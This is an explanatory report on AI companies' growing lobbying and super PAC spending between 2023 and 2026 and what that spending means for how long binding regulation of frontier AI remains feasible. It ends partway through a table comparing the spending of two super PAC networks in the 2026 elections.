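# The political power of AI companies and how long frontier AI regulation stays feasible

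## What does it mean to say that time is running out to regulate frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws that single these models out usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. A few companies build them, and the main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. By December 2026, Congress had passed no binding safety rules for frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that mostly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

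Between 2023 and 2026, these companies and their investors went from being nearly absent from American politics to spending heavily on it. They pay lobbyists to persuade legislators and officials about what the law should contain. They also fund super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Some of them also want federal law to displace state law, which is called preemption. Preemption can set a ceiling, which bars states from going beyond the federal rule, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules.

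Many observers infer that a government that does not regulate frontier AI soon will never manage to, and they describe this as a closing window. The regulatory window is the period in which legislators could pass a binding law on frontier AI developers and the law would still have effect. It can close because legislators can no longer pass such a law or because the law would no longer have effect, and either can happen without the other.

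### An argument in four steps

Stripped down, the claim runs like this:

1. AI companies grow richer.
2. They turn the wealth into political influence.
3. They use the influence to block binding law.
4. After some point, nobody can undo the block.

Steven Callander, of Stanford's business school, makes an academic version of the argument that time is running out in *Regulating AI* (2025). He treats the regulation of any new industry as a race between policymakers, who need time to learn what the rules should be, and companies, which meanwhile gather the power to block those rules.

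The first two steps are empirical and fairly easy to check, since revenues, lobbying reports and campaign filings are largely public. But the second is less automatic than it sounds. Callander argues that an industry's political weight depends on how many votes it can deliver through its workers and suppliers, where those votes are, how sympathetic the public finds it, and how much money it has. AI companies have the money, but public sympathy is less certain. In November 2026 voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Money alone can still bring an industry considerable influence. Callander's example is the cryptocurrency industry, which used its companies' huge valuations to become the largest political contributor of the 2024 election cycle.

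Step three is also empirical, but it is much harder to test, because a bill that fails after a lobbying campaign might have failed anyway. Political scientists disagree about how strongly money affects policy.

The fourth step is a forecast. Nobody yet knows how attempts to regulate AI will turn out, so the evidence for it has to come from other industries. Callander is not quite consistent on this step. He opens by warning that it may be "too late" to stop the industry once policymakers know what to do, but closes by saying that delay makes the problem harder. If regulation only gets harder, that is a reason to hurry, but the same is true of most policy. Only the "too late" claim supports the conclusion that frontier AI must be regulated now or not at all.

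Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a related argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He worries about fortunes so large that a small group of people effectively controls government policy. John D. Rockefeller's wealth came to about 2% of US GDP, which would be some $600 billion today, and Amodei put Elon Musk's at roughly $700 billion. He also argues that even without lobbying, the government has a reason to leave the companies alone, because data centers already account for a substantial fraction of US economic growth. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that any restraint on it is very difficult. Amodei has a stake in this debate because his company sells frontier AI and also campaigns for rules on it.

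The four steps leave out a further premise, that a law passed now would do more good than harm. Someone could accept all four and still think a bad early law would be worse than no law.

### Losing the votes and losing the grip

The argument above is about the political ability to pass a law, meaning majorities in Congress and a president willing to sign it. Governments could also lose the technical ability to enforce one.

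A law to regulate frontier AI could come too late to have much effect, even if legislators passed it unanimously. For example, a law might apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This works because such training currently needs a very large cluster of specialised chips, which is hard to hide. If developers find ways to reach the same capability with a small cluster, the law will no longer cover the models it was meant for. A developer could also publish a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone could then copy them, and Congress could not get the copies back by passing a law later.

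The two abilities probably don't decline in the same way. Political majorities can be lost and regained. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The claim that time is running out because of super PACs is therefore separate from the claim that it is running out because training is getting cheaper, and each needs its own evidence.

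The case for urgency may be strongest where AI companies' political power and the feasibility of enforcement connect. A lobbying victory that holds until enforcement stops being practical can do permanent damage, even if it is later reversed.

### Why a small industry can beat a large public

The reasoning behind step three comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and would be worth $50 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $15 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion. But each company has a reason to spend many millions on stopping the rule, and hardly any citizen will give up an afternoon for $50. The companies can also find each other easily because there are only five. Callander takes from Olson the lesson that anyone predicting a political outcome should weigh the organised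 groups on each side and not rely too heavily on opinion polls.

In 1971, George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, built on Olson's idea that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do, and concluded that producers would usually win (ProMarket, 2021). He wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry".

One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Stigler found that the limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. They were also looser where the average railroad haul was long, and trucks were little threat to the railroads over long distances. Texas and Louisiana protected the railroads more openly. They capped the load at 7,000 pounds for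 a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and at 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one and so did not compete with the railroad.

The usual name for this is regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. (Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out.)

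The industries Stigler described mostly wanted regulation, which people who cite him for the four-step argument tend to miss. They sought subsidies, price-fixing, curbs on substitute products and above all control over the entry of new rivals. Step three is therefore too narrow for AI, because a powerful industry might get a law that suits it instead of blocking one. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which advocates regulation, thinks AI companies have moved to seeking laws that suit them because the public is now too worried for them to oppose everything. Their next best move, she said in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Go on Charm Offensive to Avert Public Backlash*, is to "place yourself in the driver's seat".

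The same theory can therefore support the opposite conclusion about timing. The law professor Gregory Dickinson cites Olson and Stigler in arguing that legislatures should leave new technology to general rules on fraud, injury and contract. He writes in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that statutes written for one technology tend to entrench the biggest companies, because those companies shape the text.

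Stigler himself allowed for exceptions to his rule, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article. The rule may also fit AI less well, because Olson's compact group wins when its members want the same thing, and AI companies don't all agree. Anthropic, for example, has asked for mandatory testing of its own products. Callander considers this sort of split the best case for policymakers, since rival companies check each other's power and reveal useful information while they lobby.

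### Why not just regulate early?

If companies only get stronger, governments have a reason to write the rules early, but this rarely works. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is known as Collingridge's dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

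Amodei applies it to AI in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He writes that Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or might escape human control, but could not tell what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have burdened companies with paperwork and missed the real danger, so Anthropic backed disclosure rules, which at least produce information. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for government to have the power to block a model's release. The difficulty he describes was real, though one can suspect a company of finding reasons to delay regulation.

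Callander adds politics to the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators learn what AI does mainly by watching people use it, but more use also means a bigger industry with more power to stop them from acting. Regulators are therefore in a race to learn enough before companies can block them, which they would not be if researchers could find all the harms in a laboratory first.

### Where a bill can die

In the United States, stopping a law is much easier than passing one. A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, and it goes to a committee, whose chair can choose never to schedule a vote. Most bills never get past this stage. If the committee approves the bill, the leaders of the chamber decide whether it reaches the floor. The House passes bills by simple majority, but in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Both chambers must then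 agree on the same text, and the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any bill still unfinished when the two-year Congress ends has to start again.

Opponents can block a bill by winning at any one of these stages, which gives step three of the argument much of its plausibility. But the same stages also protect existing law. Companies that want Congress to override state AI laws have to get through them too, as would anyone who later tried to repeal a federal AI statute.

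Legislators can speed up a measure by attaching it to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense authorization. The Senate can also pass a bill immediately by unanimous consent if no senator objects. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try this with a bill that would require companies to keep a "kill switch" for their AI systems (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

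The November 2026 elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, with 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Even if every Democrat supports an AI bill, it needs five Republican senators to advance. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives if every member votes.

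### From Altman's testimony to the repealed order

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI models above a certain level of capability. Licensing controls who can enter a market, which Stigler argued industries try to do through regulation. But someone sincerely worried about dangerous models might also propose it, and we can't tell from the testimony which motive Altman had.

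Congress created no such agency. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release and to guard the model weights against theft. The companies faced no specific penalty for breaking these promises.

President Biden went further with an executive order on 30 October 2023. Developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. This was the first binding federal duty aimed at frontier AI. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and a successor can cancel it the same way. Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

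Congress may not have had as good a chance to regulate frontier AI in 2023 as it seems in hindsight. A leading company was asking for a licensing regime and the industry's lobbying was still small, but money was not the only obstacle. Amodei recalls that most policymakers then saw AI as something like the latest consumer app, and nobody had an agreed design for a law. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was later revoked because an election changed the president, and AI money did not obviously cause that change.

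### Windows that reopen

The word "window" comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the top of the agenda in Washington. In his 1984 account, there are three streams: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have ready, and politics, meaning elections and the public mood. A window opens when the three meet. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an often fleeting opportunity, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) say that most windows close before anyone uses them.

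Kingdon also wrote that people who miss a window must "bide their time until the next opportunity comes along", a line quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. The prospect of another opportunity weakens his apparent support for urgency. It is also the strongest reply to step four, because disasters and elections keep reopening questions that industries thought they had closed. Congress regulated the banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and it gave the federal emergency agency more authority after Hurricane Katrina.

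The autumn of 2026 is a small example. In mid-September Kennedy told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them. Most members of Congress were about to leave town, and the House leaders disagreed about whether to legislate. In NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson says that companies can slow down without the government telling them to, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, calls for immediate action by Congress. Two months later Johnson's party had lost the House, and in one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier AI developers, told the Associated Press in December that she was more optimistic about a federal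 law than a year earlier. According to the same story, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, lawmakers had not agreed on what the law should contain.

An open window guarantees nothing, of course. Universal background checks for gun buyers have had the support of more than 90% of Americans, and Congress has not enacted them. Public interest usually fades within a month of a mass shooting. On AI, any bill will have to survive a presidential veto, as Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* stresses. Without a major AI incident, comprehensive legislation may stay out of reach before the 2028 presidential race takes over, in the view of National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*

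That last condition makes it uncomfortable to rely on the next window, because if a disaster has to open it, the law comes only after the harm. Callander asks how the finance industry would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s. Congress created it in 2010, after millions of people had lost their homes. For AI, the reply to step four holds only if a later law can still do something about the disaster that reopens the question.

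## How much do AI companies spend on lobbying?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train frontier AI, each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Together they reported spending about $5.8 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology company.

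OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists four years ago, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

### What companies have to report

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists report their spending every quarter, and lobbying firms report what each client paid them. A company gives one good-faith estimate of its total, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the bills and topics it raised, the parts of government it contacted and its lobbyists. It doesn't have to reveal which side it took or how much it spent on each topic.

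Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1,560,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. This single total covers export controls, AI in health care, the Pentagon's rules on acceptable uses of AI and the budget of the Census Bureau. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the next quarter lists more than a dozen bills, again with a single total.

The totals leave out advertising, grants to think tanks, most public relations and most lobbying of state governments. Donations to super PACs appear in separate campaign filings. Companies can also pay for advice on dealing with Washington without the spending being reported. For example, the defense company TurbineOne works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its AI messaging. Neither has to disclose the fees because the firm has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms,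 Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

Companies can also choose which definition of lobbying to use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, while Nvidia uses one from tax law. The tax definition also covers state legislation and appeals to the general public, so Nvidia's totals are not strictly comparable with the others.

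Estimates based on the same filings can differ. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the three companies' third-quarter spending at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own reports add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, but these can't change the sum of three reported numbers. POGO may have added the income that outside lobbying firms reported, which would count some money twice because a company's own total normally includes what it pays those firms.

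### The figures since 2023

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Companies file their fourth-quarter reports in January, so the third quarter of 2026 is the latest available. A dash means the counts cited below don't include a total.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 0.3 | about 1.8 | almost 3 | 2.22 | 1.53 |
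| Anthropic | 0.21 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 3.53 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | – | 0.64 | almost 5 | 1.25 (Apr–Jun only) | 2.15 |
| Meta | – | – | 26.29 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet | – | about 14.8 | 16.62 | 9.4 | – |
| Microsoft | – | about 10.3 | 10.1 | 5.1 | at least 2 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 0.95 | 1.8 | 2.8 (Jan–Sep only) | – | – |

Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It used outside firms that year, starting in March according to Legis1, and began filing in its own name in 2024. Its four reports for 2024, which Legilist reproduces, total $720,000. In 2025, Anthropic's spending rose by more than 330% and OpenAI's by nearly 70%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than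 in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI's 2023 figure is calculated by subtracting its 2024 and 2025 spending from the $5.01 million that the Revolving Door Project counts for 2023 to 2025.

Nvidia's lobbying spending grew nearly eightfold in 2025, to almost $5 million. Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* attributes that total to Issue One, a political reform group. Infobae reports $6 million.

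The older companies show no such surge. Alphabet's spending rose 12% in 2025 and Microsoft's fell 2%, according to Issue One figures reported by Raw Story. (The table's 2024 figures for both are calculated from those percentages.) Amazon and Oracle also spent slightly less than in 2024, and the chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm cut their budgets substantially, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta spent about $900,000 less in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026). Meta still spent more than three times as much as Anthropic over the first nine months of 2026.

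Some published figures for Alphabet cover only Google. For the first quarter of 2026, Munis gives $4.13 million for Alphabet and all its subsidiaries, while Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives $2.9 million for Google.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, spends far more on lobbying than its peers. It had spent $1.49 million by August 2025, compared with $120,000 for Sequoia Capital, according to The American Bazaar. That was slightly more than the trade association for the whole venture capital industry. The firm spent another $1.3 million in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

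### Why the totals for 2025 don't match

News stories have put 2025 spending on AI lobbying at $71 million, more than $105 million, and almost $130 million. All three figures come from federal filings but measure different things.

Bloomberg Government arrived at almost $130 million by adding up what outside lobbying firms earned from clients whose filings mentioned AI. It left out the reports that companies file for themselves. A filing that mentions AI and five other subjects counts in full, because firms don't have to split their income by subject. The search terms included "robotics", "self-driving" and "internet of things", so some of the money has little to do with frontier AI.

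Some of the money also came from opponents of the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights from AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. The figure measures how much business AI brings to Washington's lobbyists, so it is not the AI industry's lobbying budget.

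Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* reports that eight companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying across all subjects. The eight include Snap and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, but not Anthropic or Amazon. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports $105 million for 11 large technology companies.

Different methods can produce very different figures for the same company. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft paid outside firms about $772,000 to lobby on issues related to AI and spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying overall, according to Mehlman Consulting. Bloomberg Government's method would count the $772,000, while Issue One's would count the full $2.4 million, which includes lobbying on tax and software patents.

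Issue One also changes its list of companies from one report to the next, so its totals can't be compared directly. *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms* (Minkin, 2025) covers seven companies, while the group's count for the first half of 2026 covers 11 companies and their main trade associations. Issue One found that the organisations in the later count increased their spending by 10%, from $38 million in the first half of 2025 to $41.8 million in the first half of 2026. POGO found that lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose 61% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Lobbying spending has grown only a little across technology companies as a group, but steeply at the companies that depend most on AI.

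### What the companies lobby for

A company that lists a bill in its lobbying filing may support or oppose it, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. The filings show only what a company cared enough about to discuss, so its position has to be found in its public statements.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). The antitrust protection would let competitors exchange information without breaking competition law. It could help them warn each other about dangerous models, but it would also help companies that wanted to coordinate for their own benefit. Anthropic lobbied on issues including child safety, chip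 exports and a bill that would make data center developers pay their projects' electricity costs. Nvidia lobbied on export controls, 6G networks and quantum computing.

Meta lobbies on many issues that have little to do with frontier AI. Axios reported that in the second quarter the company focused on children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy. Issue One accuses Meta of trying to slip legal immunity from child-safety and privacy claims into a children's safety bill.

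Nvidia sells chips abroad and wants looser export controls, while Anthropic has argued publicly for tighter ones. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia lobbied on what it called export control reform. According to Axios, Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make American chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before foreign ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic also backed competing bills in Illinois in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's preferred bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability even if their AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic supported a bill that would make developers publish safety plans and would set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people, Munis writes.

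Anthropic campaigns for binding rules and has outspent OpenAI on lobbying in every quarter of 2026 so far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

But Anthropic's whole lobbying budget can't be counted as money for regulation either. In early 2026 the company was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and its filings list the subjects of that dispute. Axios reported that in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its models offline and led to hurried negotiations. Some of Anthropic's lobbying money has evidently gone to protecting its own business, but outsiders can't tell how much because each filing gives only a single total.

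Steinhauser is closer to the truth when the companies are compared with the nonprofits that want regulation. Groups that work on AI risk and civil rights typically spend in the low six figures a year or less, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, while Anthropic spends that much in a few weeks.

### The number of lobbyists

The number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose from 1,332 in 2022 (11% of the total) to 3,570 in 2025 (26%), according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, counts anyone who lobbied on AI, even if they spent most of the year on other issues. These lobbyists work for hospitals, banks and universities as well as technology companies, so the rise partly reflects how many organisations now have a stake in AI policy.

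The number of lobbyists AI companies pay is more informative. Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 and Meta 86. Of the total, 31 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies. The AI laboratories' own teams are much smaller. Anthropic named seven in-house lobbyists in each of its first two reports for 2026, and OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted 18 lobbyists for OpenAI in 2024, up from three the year before.

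Lobbying on data centers has grown even faster than lobbying on AI in general. The number of lobbyists who mentioned data centers in their filings rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025, according to a Public Citizen analysis that Sludge cites. Axios reports that the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 in the same quarter of 2025.

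### Outside Washington

The binding American laws that single out frontier AI have come from the states, but federal filings mostly don't cover lobbying in Sacramento and Albany. California and New York each run their own disclosure system, and lobbyists in Brussels use the European Union's register, so no single total includes all of this lobbying.

Several large technology companies have raised their spending on AI policy in Albany since 2023. Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). In Europe, AI labs also have to deal with national governments, and OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has been in the German parliament's lobby register since April 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025).

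These gaps probably matter more for understanding the companies' record on frontier AI law than for estimating their total spending. A modest sum can have a lot of influence in a state capital, and federal totals would not include it.

### Lobbying as a share of revenue

Anthropic is the easiest AI lab to use as an example because it has published its revenue in the prospectus for a planned stock-market listing. It took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026), and its quarterly lobbying spending was $2.11 million. Multiplying both figures by four gives about $68 billion in revenue and $8.44 million in lobbying a year.

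$8.44 million ÷ $68 billion ≈ 0.012%

Anthropic spends about 12 cents on federal lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue.

A year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent a larger share of its revenue on lobbying, about 0.07%. It spent about $1 million, and the growth rate in the prospectus implies revenue of about $1.4 billion. Over the next year, its lobbying budget doubled while its revenue grew twelvefold.

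The ratio shows that a lack of money isn't what limits Anthropic's lobbying. With ten times the lobbying budget, the company would spend about $84 million a year, more than the eight companies in Issue One's count spent together in 2025, but still only about 0.12% of its revenue. Anthropic did report a net loss of $23.29 billion for the quarter, but a few million dollars more for lobbyists would be very little compared with its losses and revenue, which are both in the billions.

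The ratio can't show whether the lobbying works. A tiny share might mean that influence in Washington is cheap, or that a company soon runs out of useful meetings to pay for. The ratio also leaves out other political spending by companies and their executives. Issue One's Michael Beckel told Munis that major AI players had put almost $200 million into super PACs by April 2026. That is more than 20 times Anthropic's annualized lobbying spending.

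## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 elections?

Two rival networks of super PACs together spent at least $117 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's totals. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation of AI and gets most of its money from OpenAI's president and a few venture capitalists. Public First wants stricter rules, and its largest known donor is Anthropic. Most of each network's candidates won. But Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats and lost the competitive race on which it spent the most.

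### A strategy from crypto

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. They ran ads on whatever issues would move voters in each race, and those issues rarely included cryptocurrency.

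Fairshake also made an example of Katie Porter early on, spending $10 million to attack her when she ran for the Senate in California as a progressive. She lost to Adam Schiff, whom people saw as friendlier to the crypto industry. Later that year Fairshake spent $40 million to help a Republican unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic who led the Senate Banking Committee.

The attack on Porter was worth more to the industry than one Senate seat, because it could make many other politicians wary of opposing the industry without further spending. Doug Calidas, who works for a group that wants tougher AI rules, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were scared the AI industry would do the same to them.

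It was never clear that crypto's political strategy would work for AI. Part of the AI industry pays to defend regulation, whereas no part of the crypto industry did. Voters also have opinions about AI. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First, told NOTUS that because of this, the industry couldn't "co-opt a complacent public." Even Fairshake's biggest success, the defeat of Brown, didn't last, since he beat a Republican incumbent in November 2026, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

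### The committees and their donors

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave it $12.5 million that year, and so did Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. It passes most of its money on to other committees. By November 2026 it had given $20 million each to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

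It also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI. NOTUS explains that such a group can run advertisements that praise or criticize a named candidate on AI. As long as it avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total, and it never has to name its donors.

This structure makes the network's size hard to measure. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates, including the nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The main super PAC reported only about $76 million in income to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for the period up to 14 October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). It had paid out $52 million by then, including $47 million to other committees. Adding that $47 million to those committees' own spending would count the same money twice.

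It can also be hard to see who ends up with the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules.

Meta focused its spending on the states. It announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another committee, the American Technology Excellence Project. AI money also reached smaller state contests, including Delaware's Democratic primary for attorney general, where a new group with links to the industry bought a burst of advertisements (Baker, 2026, *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*).

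Carson founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, in response to Leading the Future. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, funds one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. The nonprofit had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Amodei personally gave another $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC.

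*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million on the condition that the group not spend the money on elections. Koltai's figures are compatible with that, because the nonprofit's $40 million from other donors could cover the roughly $24 million it had passed to its super PACs. The condition may still matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

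### Advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by the two networks and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also used opposite messages about Trump to support a Republican and a Democrat in Texas.

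Leaving AI out of a campaign makes sense because voters don't like it. But a candidate who wins on immigration or the price of groceries has made no public promise about AI and has no mandate from voters on it. To get anything in return, donors must rely on his gratitude, his existing views or his fear of losing their support next time.

### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. When he ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future chose him as its first target. The district is heavily Democratic, so the party's June 2026 primary would in effect decide the seat.

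Think Big's attacks were about immigration. Bores used to work for Palantir, a data company that contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and the committee urged voters in mailings and text messages to reject his "hypocrisy on ICE". Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's donors.

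Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him, while HR NEWS (2026) gives $13.2 million, based on a tally of FEC filings. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports $19 million from all the super PACs that supported Bores for his position on AI safety. By Sledge's count, the two main networks spent $21.3 million on this one candidate, 42% of everything they spent in primaries nationwide.

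Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, had 39.1%.

The race was close enough that $8 million of AI money might have ended Bores's campaign, but Lasher was already the favourite. He had the endorsements of the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC funded by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that made spending on the two sides nearly even, with about $18 million against Bores and $15 million for him.

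The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, so Calvin has a motive to credit the backlash. Calvin also noted that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result. Asked about it, the group's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework for AI.

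The industry gained little on policy from the result. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

Leading the Future then lost some of its donors because of the campaign. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation, about three times what the network had spent against Bores. In mid-October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again.

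### The November results

Both networks spent much less on the general election than on the primaries. The table combines NDTV Profit's totals, Sledge's counts, and a figure for Leading the Future's primary spending from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First's primary spending is Sledge's total for both networks minus that figure, so it is approximate.

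| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
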